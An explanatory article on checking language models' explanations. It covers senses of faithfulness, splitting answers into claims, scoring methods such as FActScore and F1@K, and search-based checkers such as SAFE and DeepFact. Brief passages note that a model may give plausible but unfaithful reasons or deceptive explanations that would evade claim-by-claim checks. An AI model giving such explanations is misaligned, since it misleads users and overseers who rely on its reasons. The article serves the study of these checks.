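# Checking a language model's explanations: LLM judges, retrieved evidence, Chain-of-Verification and tests of faithfulness

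## What it means to verify a model's explanation

A language model is a program that learns from large collections of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. People ask these models questions from medicine, law, fact-checking and schoolwork, and the models usually give reasons with their answers. A model may write its reasons before the final answer, as step-by-step working called a chain of thought, or afterwards, when the user asks why. In both cases the reasons form an explanation, which readers rely on when deciding whether to accept the answer.

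Several research communities check models' explanations, but they use different terms. Summarisation researchers check whether a text says only what its source supports. Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, check whether an explanation describes what the model actually did. More recently, people working on AI oversight have proposed having one model read another's chain of thought for signs of problems. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another, so calling it "verified" means little unless readers know what it was compared with.

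### One answer, four claims

Suppose a user asks whether Texas was part of the United States when the Mexican–American War began. The model answers "yes" and gives four claims, a claim being a statement that someone can check on its own:

- Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836.
- The United States annexed Texas in 1845.
- The war began in 1848.
- So Texas had been American for three years when the war began.

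A claim has evidence support if it follows from a given document, search result or database record. Any standard history supports the dates 1836 and 1845 but contradicts the 1848 date, since fighting began in April 1846 and 1848 is the year of the peace treaty. It also contradicts the three-year figure, because the annexation took effect at the end of December 1845, about four months before the war.

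Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence the checker has. The Library of Congress, in *The Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*, traces the war to a dispute over the US annexation of Texas. That statement makes the answer "yes" likely but doesn't give the war's starting date, so a checker who had retrieved nothing else could neither confirm nor refute the claim that the war began in 1848. A document that misprinted the starting date as 1848 would fully support the claim, even though the claim is false.

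An explanation is internally consistent if its parts agree with each other and the model gives the same account when asked again. The parts agree here, since 1848 minus 1845 is three and "yes" follows if the annexation came before the war. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, make the same distinction using the terms groundedness and validity. They give the example of a false step, "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The step is ungrounded if the supplied text gives 1955, and it is invalid if earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76. In their terms, the three-year figure is valid but ungrounded.

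Reasoning faithfulness concerns whether the explanation reflects what actually led the model to its answer, and the four claims do not help determine this. The model may have worked through the dates, or it may have relied on a loose association between Texas, annexation and the war, or on a tendency to answer "yes" to questions of this form, and produced the dates to match. The explanation could be worded identically in every case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use proxies, many of which are counterfactual tests that change the input and check whether the answer changes.

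Correcting the war date to 1846 and the three years to four months would leave the explanation fully supported and free of contradictions, but it wouldn't show whether the explanation is faithful. If the model did subtract 1845 from 1848, the original explanation faithfully described bad reasoning.

The word "consistency" can blur this difference. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-consistency" both for agreement among a model's answers, such as the same reply to two phrasings of a question, and for agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. The first is internal consistency. The second is much closer to reasoning faithfulness, and comparing sentences within a single explanation can't establish it.

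### Right answers with faulty reasons

The Texas answer is right although half of its explanation is wrong. In a smaller example from Advani (2026), *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, a model asked for 15 percent of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 but gives the product as 12, which is the right answer because the two mistakes cancel. Advani tested three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on arithmetic, multi-step factual questions and school science. Depending on the model, between 50 and 69 percent of correct answers came with flawed reasoning. Three judges (language models prompted or trained to assess another model's output) scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and an explanation counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. The percentages depend on this cut-off. For example, a two-step solution with one fully correct step and one half-credit step averages 0.75, so it counted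 as flawed.

Stronger models did better on harder problems, though under a different rule for what counts as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 numbered solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and located the first false step, if any, in each solution. They did not count a plausible step with a thin justification as false. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16 percent) contained an error. Neither this figure nor the earlier one gives a general rate, because the tasks and standards differ so much. Lee and Hockenmaier cite another benchmark, ProcessBench, where as many as 51.8 percent of solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning on olympiad-level mathematics.

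Flawed reasoning is also hard to catch when the answer is correct. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems with sound solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answer. They dropped a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the results. Each could solve the original problems at least 94.7 percent of the time, but GPT-5 recognised only 51.6 percent of the spoiled solutions as flawed, and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4 percent. Human participants reached 74.5 percent on an easier selection.

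Some of those misses are arguable, since people were also close to chance on solutions with a deleted step, and how much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of convention. But Sun and colleagues also found that the models often solved the problem themselves first and then looked for the same answer in the solution. A grader who did this on the Texas question would answer "yes", find the same answer in the solution, and could easily overlook 1848.

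### Two meanings of "faithful"

Two papers from 2020 use the word "faithful" in different senses, and both senses are still current.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary faithful when the source document supports everything in it. Unsupported material is a hallucination, which is intrinsic if it misrepresents what the document contains and extrinsic if it adds something from outside. Faithfulness in this sense differs from truth, so a correct statement can be unfaithful. For example, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article never mentioned the year. Annotators also found unsupported material in 76.9 percent of the summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, because journalists add background that they know. In the machine-written summaries, though,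 over 90 percent of the extrinsic additions were wrong.

*TRUE* (2022), a later comparison of automatic methods for this kind of checking, is stricter still. It requires a text to stick to its source regardless of real-world facts. It also treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms, so "factual" there means supported by the source, not necessarily true.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this reasoning faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. They argue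 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights would misdescribe how the model decides. Faithfulness also can't be judged by whether the model's answer is correct, since an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which tasks, rather than whether it is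 faithful, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find some input on which it fails.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses the term in another sense, which is closest to internal consistency. It counts a chain of thought as faithful when each step follows from the steps before it and no essential step is missing. The Texas explanation is unfaithful to an accurate history book but faithful by Mittal and Arike's standard. Whether it is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard is undetermined.

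### Counting a check's errors

A flag is a check's verdict that a claim, step or explanation is faulty. Suppose someone runs a check on 100 claims, 20 of them faulty, with this result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the check flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Many papers call it sensitivity or recall. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the check wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 percent. Specificity is the share of sound items that the check does not flag, here 90 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 23, or 65 percent.

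Precision depends on how common faults are, but the detection rate and the false alarm rate do not. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) explain this in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists who assess AI tools. If the same check is run on 1,000 claims, 20 of them faulty, it still flags 15 of the faulty claims but now also flags 98 sound ones, so precision drops to 13 percent. A test set in which half the items are faulty can therefore greatly overstate a check's precision in everyday use, where faults may be rarer.

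Mittal and Arike took 450 correct mathematical solutions, had a model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed, and asked judges about that step. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7 percent of the broken steps and o4-mini caught 92.0 percent, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also wrongly flagged 29.6 percent of the original, sound steps, compared with 10.4 percent for o4-mini. At those rates, if one step in twenty were faulty, about one in seven of DeepSeek-V3.1's flags would be right, compared with nearly one in three of o4-mini's.

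Many checks return a score, and the user has to choose a cut-off for flagging. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a check's performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that the check scores a random faulty item as worse than a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two faulty claims have support scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and three sound claims have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the faulty claim scores lower in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The user still has to choose a cut-off, and Klontzas and colleagues warn that AUROC can look misleadingly high where the condition of interest is rare.

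Papers also differ on which class they call positive, so readers have to check this before comparing figures. In *TRUE*, the positive class is inconsistent text. Mittal and Arike have their judges return 1 for a sound step, yet a "false positive" in their results is a sound step that the judge flagged. When sound items are the positive class, "recall" means the share of sound items that the check lets through, so recall in the table above would be 90 percent instead of 75. AUROC is the same under either convention, but *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* notes that the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, changes. The 100 verdicts in the table give an F1 of 0.70 with faulty claims as the positive class and 0.92 with sound ones.

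All of these measures require knowing which items are faulty, and even experts disagree about that. Yeadon and colleagues obtained labels from physicists and, separately, from a debate between language models. The two agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6 percent of cases, on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79.3 percent, and, where both named a faulty step, on which step it was in only 51.4 percent. The number of faults also depends on the counting rule. Yeadon and colleagues record only the first false step, which in the Texas explanation is the 1848 date, whereas a claim-by-claim check against a history book would count two faults.

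### What each method compares

The table below lists the main methods. Entries for reasoning faithfulness are marked "partly" because those tests rely on proxies, which do not always give consistent results. When Sun trained models to do well on one faithfulness measure, their scores on other measures did not consistently improve.

| Method | What it compares the explanation with | What it can answer |
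|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against retrieved evidence | Documents, search results or database records | Evidence support |
| A judge without documents | The explanation's other steps and the judge's own knowledge | Internal consistency; evidence support only once someone supplies the evidence |
| Asking again | Other answers from the same model | Internal consistency |
| Chain-of-Verification, in which a model answers questions about its own draft | The model's new answers | Internal consistency; evidence support if the answers draw on retrieved documents |
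| Counterfactual and cue tests | The model's answer after a change to the input | Reasoning faithfulness, partly |
| Cutting or altering the chain of thought | The model's answer after the edit | Reasoning faithfulness, partly |
| Unlearning a step, or examining the model's internals | The answer once the model has lost the relevant knowledge, or activity inside the model | Reasoning faithfulness, partly |

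## Splitting an explanation into claims that can be checked

The four claims about Texas came ready separated, but models mostly write running prose. Suppose the explanation had read like this:

Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836. The United States annexed it in 1845, so it had been American for three years when the war began in 1848.

The last sentence contains one true statement and two false ones, so neither "supported" nor "unsupported" describes the whole sentence. Such mixtures are common. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined short biographies written by ChatGPT and found an average of 4.4 statements per sentence. In 40 percent of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the statements but not others.

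### From sentences to claims

The first step is to pick out the statements that someone could check. "Good question!" states nothing, so it can be left out. The clause beginning with "so" is harder to classify because it is a conclusion. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) check models' answers about videos against the footage and sound. They keep only sentences that describe something a viewer could see or hear, and drop reasoning steps. On 580 sentences labelled by people, the best model at this sorting, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.2 percent (the average of its accuracy on checkable and on uncheckable sentences).

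Dropping the reasoning means the checker doesn't need a document for every inference. But in the Texas explanation, it would also remove the three-year claim, which can be disproved with a history book. It is safer to keep a conclusion that someone could look up, and to mark it as a conclusion so that a later check can also compare it with the steps before it.

Next come splitting and rewriting. Each claim should make one statement, and a reader who sees nothing else should understand it.

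| Sentence | Claim as first split | Claim rewritten to stand alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836. | (no change) |
| 3 | The United States annexed it in 1845. | The United States annexed Texas in 1845. |
| 3 | The war began in 1848. | The Mexican–American War began in 1848. |
| 3 | It had been American for three years by then. | Texas had been part of the United States for three years when the Mexican–American War began. |

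Rewriting a claim can change the verdict. "The war began in 1848" is true of the First Schleswig War, so a search on those words alone might return a document that supports it. "By then" is a bigger problem because it can be read in two ways. The claim is close to true if the phrase is rewritten as "by 1848", since the annexation took effect at the end of 1845, but false if it is rewritten as "when the war began". The user asked about the start of the war, so the rewriter needs the question to identify the second reading as the right one.

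Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, therefore give their splitting model the question and up to two sentences on either side of the one it is working on. The model then goes through four steps in a single call:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable, and keeps that part.
2. It rewrites that part so that it stands alone, or reports that it can't.
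3. It notes relations that the meaning depends on, such as cause, time order, negation or who said something.
4. It splits the rewritten sentence into claims that preserve those relations.

Here each sentence is rewritten before it is split into claims. Wan and colleagues also found that a separate rewriting step helps slightly. They scored Gemini 3 Pro's claims by word overlap with claims that people had written for the same sentences. The score was 81.8 with a separate rewriting step, 79.8 without rewriting, and 78.8 when the model rewrote and split the sentence in one step.

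Ordinary software can catch some of the mistakes. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) parses each claim's grammar to find claims that still contain two statements, searches for missing names, dates and numbers, and compares claims to find near-duplicates. In one example, a sentence about Albert Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The test for missing names doesn't flag this, because "Albert Einstein" still appears in another claim, so a separate test looks for claims that can't stand alone. The program then puts the name back. A language model may attempt only one repair per sentence, because it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones.

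Each claim also needs a link to the sentence it came from. Wan and colleagues want every claim to keep its sentence's citations, but their best model copied the citation list exactly only 86.4 percent of the time. A program that splits one sentence at a time can avoid this problem by attaching the sentence number itself. Restoring lost links is laborious, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *ElementCheck*. They started from a benchmark of 6,953 claims with no record of their source sentences, so they had to match claims to sentences by similarity and have GPT-5.1 confirm each match.

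### From verdicts to a score

Once each claim has a verdict, the simplest summary is the share of claims that the evidence supports. This is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023:

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

The Texas explanation scores 2/4, or 0.5. Min and colleagues computed this score for biographies of 183 people. A model split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits and checked the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent.

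The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies and Wikipedia, but the claims in an explanation often don't matter equally. The score gives the date of Texan independence as much weight as the date of the war, although the answer depends only on the annexation and the date of the war.

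FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that are supported. A model can raise its score by saying less. If the whole explanation were "The United States annexed Texas in 1845", the score would go from 0.5 to 1, but the reader would no longer learn when the war began. Refusing to answer doesn't lower the score either, since the average covers only the prompts that the model answered. ChatGPT declined to answer 14.2 percent of the prompts.

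Wei and colleagues added a recall term in 2024, in the paper that introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. (The same paper introduced SAFE, a checker that looks each claim up with Google Search.) As *FactReasoner* (2025) explains, their measure, F1@K, depends on a number K, the count of supported claims at which an answer earns full recall. With S supported claims out of N in total:

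- precision P = S ÷ N
- recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S exceeds K
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

With K = 4, the measure ranks three versions of the Texas explanation as follows:

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims, two supported | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "The United States annexed Texas in 1845" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Only the two supported claims | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

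Precision can't separate the last two rows and puts both far above the original. F1@4 puts the single safe claim at the bottom.

However, the ranking depends on K. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K to the median number of claims across all models' answers in a domain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) covers tasks where the input lists the claims a text must include, and sets K to the number of claims listed. A checker could argue that the Texas question needs only two facts, the date of annexation and the date of the war. With K = 2, the original explanation and the single safe claim tie at 0.67. The original gets full recall because the irrelevant 1836 date counts as one of the two facts.

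F1@K also rewards length until the number of supported claims reaches K. An explanation with four supported claims out of eight has the same error rate as one with two out of four, but its F1@4 is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Rewarding length may suit an encyclopedia article, but a longer explanation isn't necessarily better. Min and colleagues recommend reporting precision together with the number of claims and the rate of refusals. In their data, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. For explanations, a count such as "two of four claims supported" is usually more informative than precision or F1@K.

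### How much to put in one claim

Checking small claims separately shows exactly where an error is. Separating the annexation from the start of the war, for instance, isolates the wrong date. But splitting can remove words that limit a claim. "One textbook says that the war began in 1848" may become "The war began in 1848", which would get a different verdict.

Splitting a sentence into more claims also creates more chances for the check to make a mistake. Suppose a sentence passes only if all its claims pass, and the check wrongly flags 10 percent of sound claims, with each error independent of the others. A sound sentence split into four claims then fails 34 percent of the time, and one split into ten fails 65 percent.

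In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same claim size works best for every verifier, the model that decides whether a claim is supported. They repeatedly merged single-fact claims from the FActScore data in pairs to make claims with 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They also broke single facts into near-empty fragments. They measured each verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on single facts, while a smaller T5 model fine-tuned for this task was most confident on claims with four facts.

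Their system, DyDecomp, trains a small component to decide whether a language model should split a claim further, rewarding it when the verifier's confidence rises. On claims with two or four facts, confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with four fixed ways of splitting. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on claims from PerplexityAI, but Lu and colleagues report only a negligible gain on claims from ChatGPT. Their detailed results are less favourable. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, checked against retrieved passages, accuracy was 0.65 with DyDecomp and 0.84 with FActScore's splitting prompt, although confidence was slightly higher with DyDecomp. The researchers attribute the gap between confidence and accuracy to a verifier too weak for the harder claims.

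Magomere and colleagues train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to split text into claims that help a verifier reach the right verdict. It first learns to imitate about 13,700 splits written by a model fifty times larger. They then train it with reinforcement learning on 2,300 labelled examples, using a reward made of three equal parts. The first is for correct formatting. The second is higher the closer the verifier's probability is to the true label. The third comes from a judge that checks whether each claim is a single verifiable statement, keeps the necessary qualifiers, names things explicitly and adds nothing.

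They compared splitters on six test settings, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported text:

| Splitter | Average claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, Llama 8B | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore prompt, Llama 8B | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, Llama 8B, untrained | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| The same prompt, Llama 405B | 8.7 | 71.1 |
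| Magomere and colleagues' trained Llama 8B | 8.1 | 71.8 |

With the prompt unchanged, training raised the model's score by 2.6 points, to the level of a much larger model. The comparison with DyDecomp is less controlled, because DyDecomp used its original verifier, which was different. Still, DyDecomp's very coarse claims hurt detection. Among long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it detected only 8 percent of the unsupported ones. The trained splitter detected 50 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 39 percent of the supported ones.

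Training the splitter did not improve results everywhere. On a set of world-knowledge questions, the trained splitter scored 67.2, while its untrained version scored 68.6. When Magomere and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and rewarded only formatting and the verifier's result, the splitter produced fewer, coarser claims and scored 64.9 on the same questions. With a different verifier, the trained splitter still beat an untrained one on five of the six settings, but its macro-F1 on the Copilot answers was only 18.7. Anyone setting up a check should therefore test several claim sizes on a labelled sample with the verifier they plan to use, and test again if they change verifiers.

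Wang and colleagues question whether every sentence needs splitting. ElementCheck draws a graph of the entities in a sentence and the factual connections between them. If the graph is connected and compact, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges the connections one by one, and the system rewrites the uncertain ones as claims and searches again. On 2,468 sentences that all the compared systems covered, ElementCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 57.1 percent at sorting text into supported, refuted and undecidable, compared with 51.8 percent for VeriScore. The two were about equal at separating supported text from everything else.

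The graph seems to matter little. Balanced accuracy was 66.1 percent when the graph was used to choose which sentences to check more closely, and between 65.1 and 65.7 percent when the same number were chosen at random, by length or by number of entities. The result supports keeping simple sentences whole more than it supports any particular way of finding the complex ones.

### When the list of claims is wrong

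A model that extracts claims may also correct them. Given "the war began in 1848", it may write "The Mexican–American War began in 1846", and the check then passes a claim that was not in the explanation. To prevent this, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar instruct the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong (*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, 2026). But exact copying can leave pronouns cut off from the names they refer to. They report that such pronouns are the main bottleneck in their system and cause false contradictions. A workable compromise is to let the extractor replace pronouns and vague references but nothing else. A search like the one in *CREDENCE*, for dates and numbers that appear in the sentence but in none of its claims, would then detect that 1848 was missing.

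Extractors also add claims that the answer doesn't make. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a study of biomedical answers, reports invented claims in 6 percent of the 50 claim sets its authors inspected. The verifier correctly marked these claims as unsupported, but that result is misleading because the error came from the extractor, not the answer. Tracing each claim back to its sentence in the answer is the only way to detect this. Such errors can be rarer, as in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), where two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that couldn't be understood on their own. Those claims came from only 15 answers, however.

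Claims that the extractor never produces are harder to notice, because they never receive a verdict. Oukelmoun and colleagues cap the list at ten claims, so a long explanation can lose its later steps. Extracted claims can also be incomplete. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which extracts companies' promises from their share-offering documents, lists claims that lack content needed to interpret the promise, and claims that merge two promises into one.

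When splitting misses claims, it can leave sentences with no claim attached, so a check should report how many sentences received a verdict. Wang and colleagues report this for several systems. When FastFact used GPT-4o-mini, they could match its verdicts to an average of 44 percent of the checkable sentences, compared with 96 percent for SAFE. An accuracy figure for FastFact in that setting therefore leaves out more than half of the checkable sentences.

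Trivial claims distort the score in the other direction. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and get perfect precision. F1@K doesn't prevent this. If the Texas explanation also included six statements such as "Texas is a place" and "Mexico is a country", eight of its ten claims would be supported. Precision would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and F1@4 from 0.5 to 0.89, even though the explanation would still contain both errors.

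The splitter can inflate the score in this way even when the model under test adds no padding. When Magomere and colleagues had annotators rate the splits, those from FActScore's prompt scored near zero on uniqueness, and some stated only that a date was a date. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated. Similarity measures can find the repeats, but deciding what is informative takes judgment. A reader can check a high score by looking through the list of supported claims for repeated or uninformative ones.

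### What a list of claims leaves out

An explanation can mislead even if every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a test set of texts in which each claim agrees with the source but the claims together tell a false story. For example, a model could write that Texas became an independent republic in 1836 and that the United States and Mexico later went to war over it. Both statements are true, but together they wrongly suggest that Texas was still independent when the war began. The explanation would get a perfect score from any method that checks each claim separately. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit writing that contains deliberate or implicit deception, and someone checking a model's reasons can't always rule out such deception. Detecting a misleading combination of claims requires comparing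 the whole account with the source, including the order of events.

Omissions also go undetected, because the checker tests only the claims that the text makes. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. F1@K would show only that the text was short. To find the gap, a checker needs a list made beforehand of what a complete answer must contain.

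Splitting also removes the inference that connects the claims. Separate verdicts on the Texas claims can't show that the three-year figure, though false, follows from the two dates before it. Magomere and colleagues' splitter preserves relations within a sentence, but they acknowledge that it can miss relations between sentences because it handles one sentence at a time. The checker can keep the connection by noting that the three-year claim depends on the claims about the annexation and the start of the war.

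## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Once the Texas explanation is split into four claims, a checker needs something to compare them with. If the user has supplied a document, such as a chapter on the Mexican–American War, the checker only has to decide whether it supports each claim. Otherwise the checker has to find evidence first, usually with a search engine, though in a field like chemistry it may use a database. A bad search can then lead to a wrong verdict even if the checker reads the results correctly, so a checker that does well with supplied documents may do much worse on the open web.

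Checking answers from the model's memory, without a search, risks overrating them. *SAGE* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an old model, estimated the accuracy of its own answers to one set of questions at 81 percent when it graded them from memory. When it graded them using search results, its estimate fell to 64 percent, close to the 63 percent they scored against reference answers.

### Searching for evidence with SAFE

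SAFE, Wei and colleagues' 2024 checker, is still a common point of comparison. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe how it works. For the claim "The war began in 1848", the steps would be:

1. A language model rewrites the claim so that it names the war.
2. The model decides whether the claim is relevant to the user's question, and drops it if not.
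3. The model writes a query, such as "Mexican–American War start date", and the program sends it to Google.
4. The model reads the results and writes another query, perhaps "first battle Mexican–American War". By default, SAFE makes five searches per claim.
5. The model decides whether the collected results support the claim.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with human ratings of about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat, the two agreed 72 percent of the time, and SAFE cost about one-twentieth as much as the human raters. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases and the human raters in 19, as The Decoder reports. If that sample is representative, SAFE was right on at most 93 percent of all the facts and the raters on at most 77 percent, since the two may sometimes have agreed on a wrong verdict.

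The paper described this performance as "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that the word might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker, because the comparison didn't include professional fact-checkers.

The raters also had less evidence than SAFE, which could search the web. Their ratings came from the FActScore data, for which Min and colleagues had limited annotators to preset Wikipedia pages. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't support this, but the film's page does. A rater who followed the instructions would mark the claim as unsupported, and a SAFE rating of "supported" would be correct even though the rater had made no mistake.

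In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently labelled 200 FActScore claims and agreed on 73 percent of them, so 72 percent agreement is not especially low for this material.

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. Three annotators with full internet access rated 786 facts from biographies, and the majority verdict was treated as correct. SAFE did better against these ratings, but a simpler method, BAFE, did better still. BAFE reads one Wikipedia page and makes a single Google search only if that page doesn't support the claim.

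| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's automatic version | 70.0% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results and that short search snippets could mislead the model because they lacked context.

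Searching again can still help if the new query targets what is missing. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. With ten search results per sentence, it detected only 16 percent of unsupported sentences. The detection rate fell to 11 percent with twenty results and to 9 percent with text from full web pages. When the system instead searched again only for the uncertain part of a sentence, the detection rate rose to 52 percent, but the false alarm rate doubled from about 5.5 to 11 percent.

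### What has replaced SAFE

Later systems search less or more selectively. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and searches once for each. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 34 searches per long answer for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. Across their three test sets, SAFE's balanced accuracy at separating supported sentences from the rest was 53.5 percent, barely better than guessing, while VeriScore's was 64.5 percent. But VeriScore gave verdicts on only 74 percent of the sentences, fewer than SAFE. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter model on VeriScore's output to extract and verify all the claims in a single pass. The model scored 58.4 percent in the same comparison.

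None of these methods suits the reports written by research agents, which are models that search the web over many steps and write up what they find. The evidence for a claim may be spread over a whole scientific paper, so search snippets are rarely enough to check it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker for such reports called DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and then queries each document with detailed follow-up questions. If the evidence is still insufficient, it starts another round.

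DeepFact-Eval correctly judged 83.4 percent of 621 claims from research reports, compared with 55.9 percent for SAFE, when both systems used GPT-4.1 as the reader. SAFE wrongly flagged 59 percent of the supported claims, while DeepFact-Eval wrongly flagged 12 percent. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers like SAFE often default to "unsupported" when their search fails.

DeepFact-Eval's better result costs about $1.16 per claim, more than twice what Zhao and colleagues paid to have SAFE check an entire answer. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but it also lowers the accuracy to 76.3 percent.

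The comparison may also favour DeepFact-Eval, because it helped produce the labels it is scored against. Huang and colleagues first had researchers with PhD-level expertise label claims in their own fields. On hidden test claims with known answers, four-fifths of which contained planted errors, these experts were right only 60.8 percent of the time. They then reviewed verdicts and reasons from three agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval, and changed a label when an agent's evidence was stronger. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9 percent. The review therefore made the labels much more accurate, but they may still share some of DeepFact-Eval's errors.

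### How an entailment model gives a verdict

Once there is a document, a checker doesn't need a large model to read it. An entailment model, usually a small one, scores whether one text follows from another. A typical check has four steps:

1. Cut the document into passages.
2. Give the model each passage together with the claim, and record a support score between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the highest score.
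4. Pass the claim if that score is above a threshold, often 0.5.

As a formula, with M(p, c) as the score for passage p and claim c:

support(c) = the largest M(p, c) over all passages p

*MiniCheck* (2024) applies this rule to a set of documents, so a claim passes if any one of them supports it. The rule works well for "The United States annexed Texas in 1845", because one sentence in one passage is enough. It fails when the evidence is split. Suppose the claim is "The United States annexed Texas before the Mexican–American War began", and a long history book gives the two dates in different chapters:

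| Passage | Relevant content | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 2 | The annexation took effect in December 1845 | 0.30 |
| Chapter 5 | Fighting began in April 1846 | 0.25 |
| All others | Nothing about either date | below 0.10 |

The highest score is 0.30, so the check flags the claim, even though the book proves it. Each passage contains only half of the evidence, and taking the highest score doesn't combine them. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would pass this claim, but also many that are only half supported.

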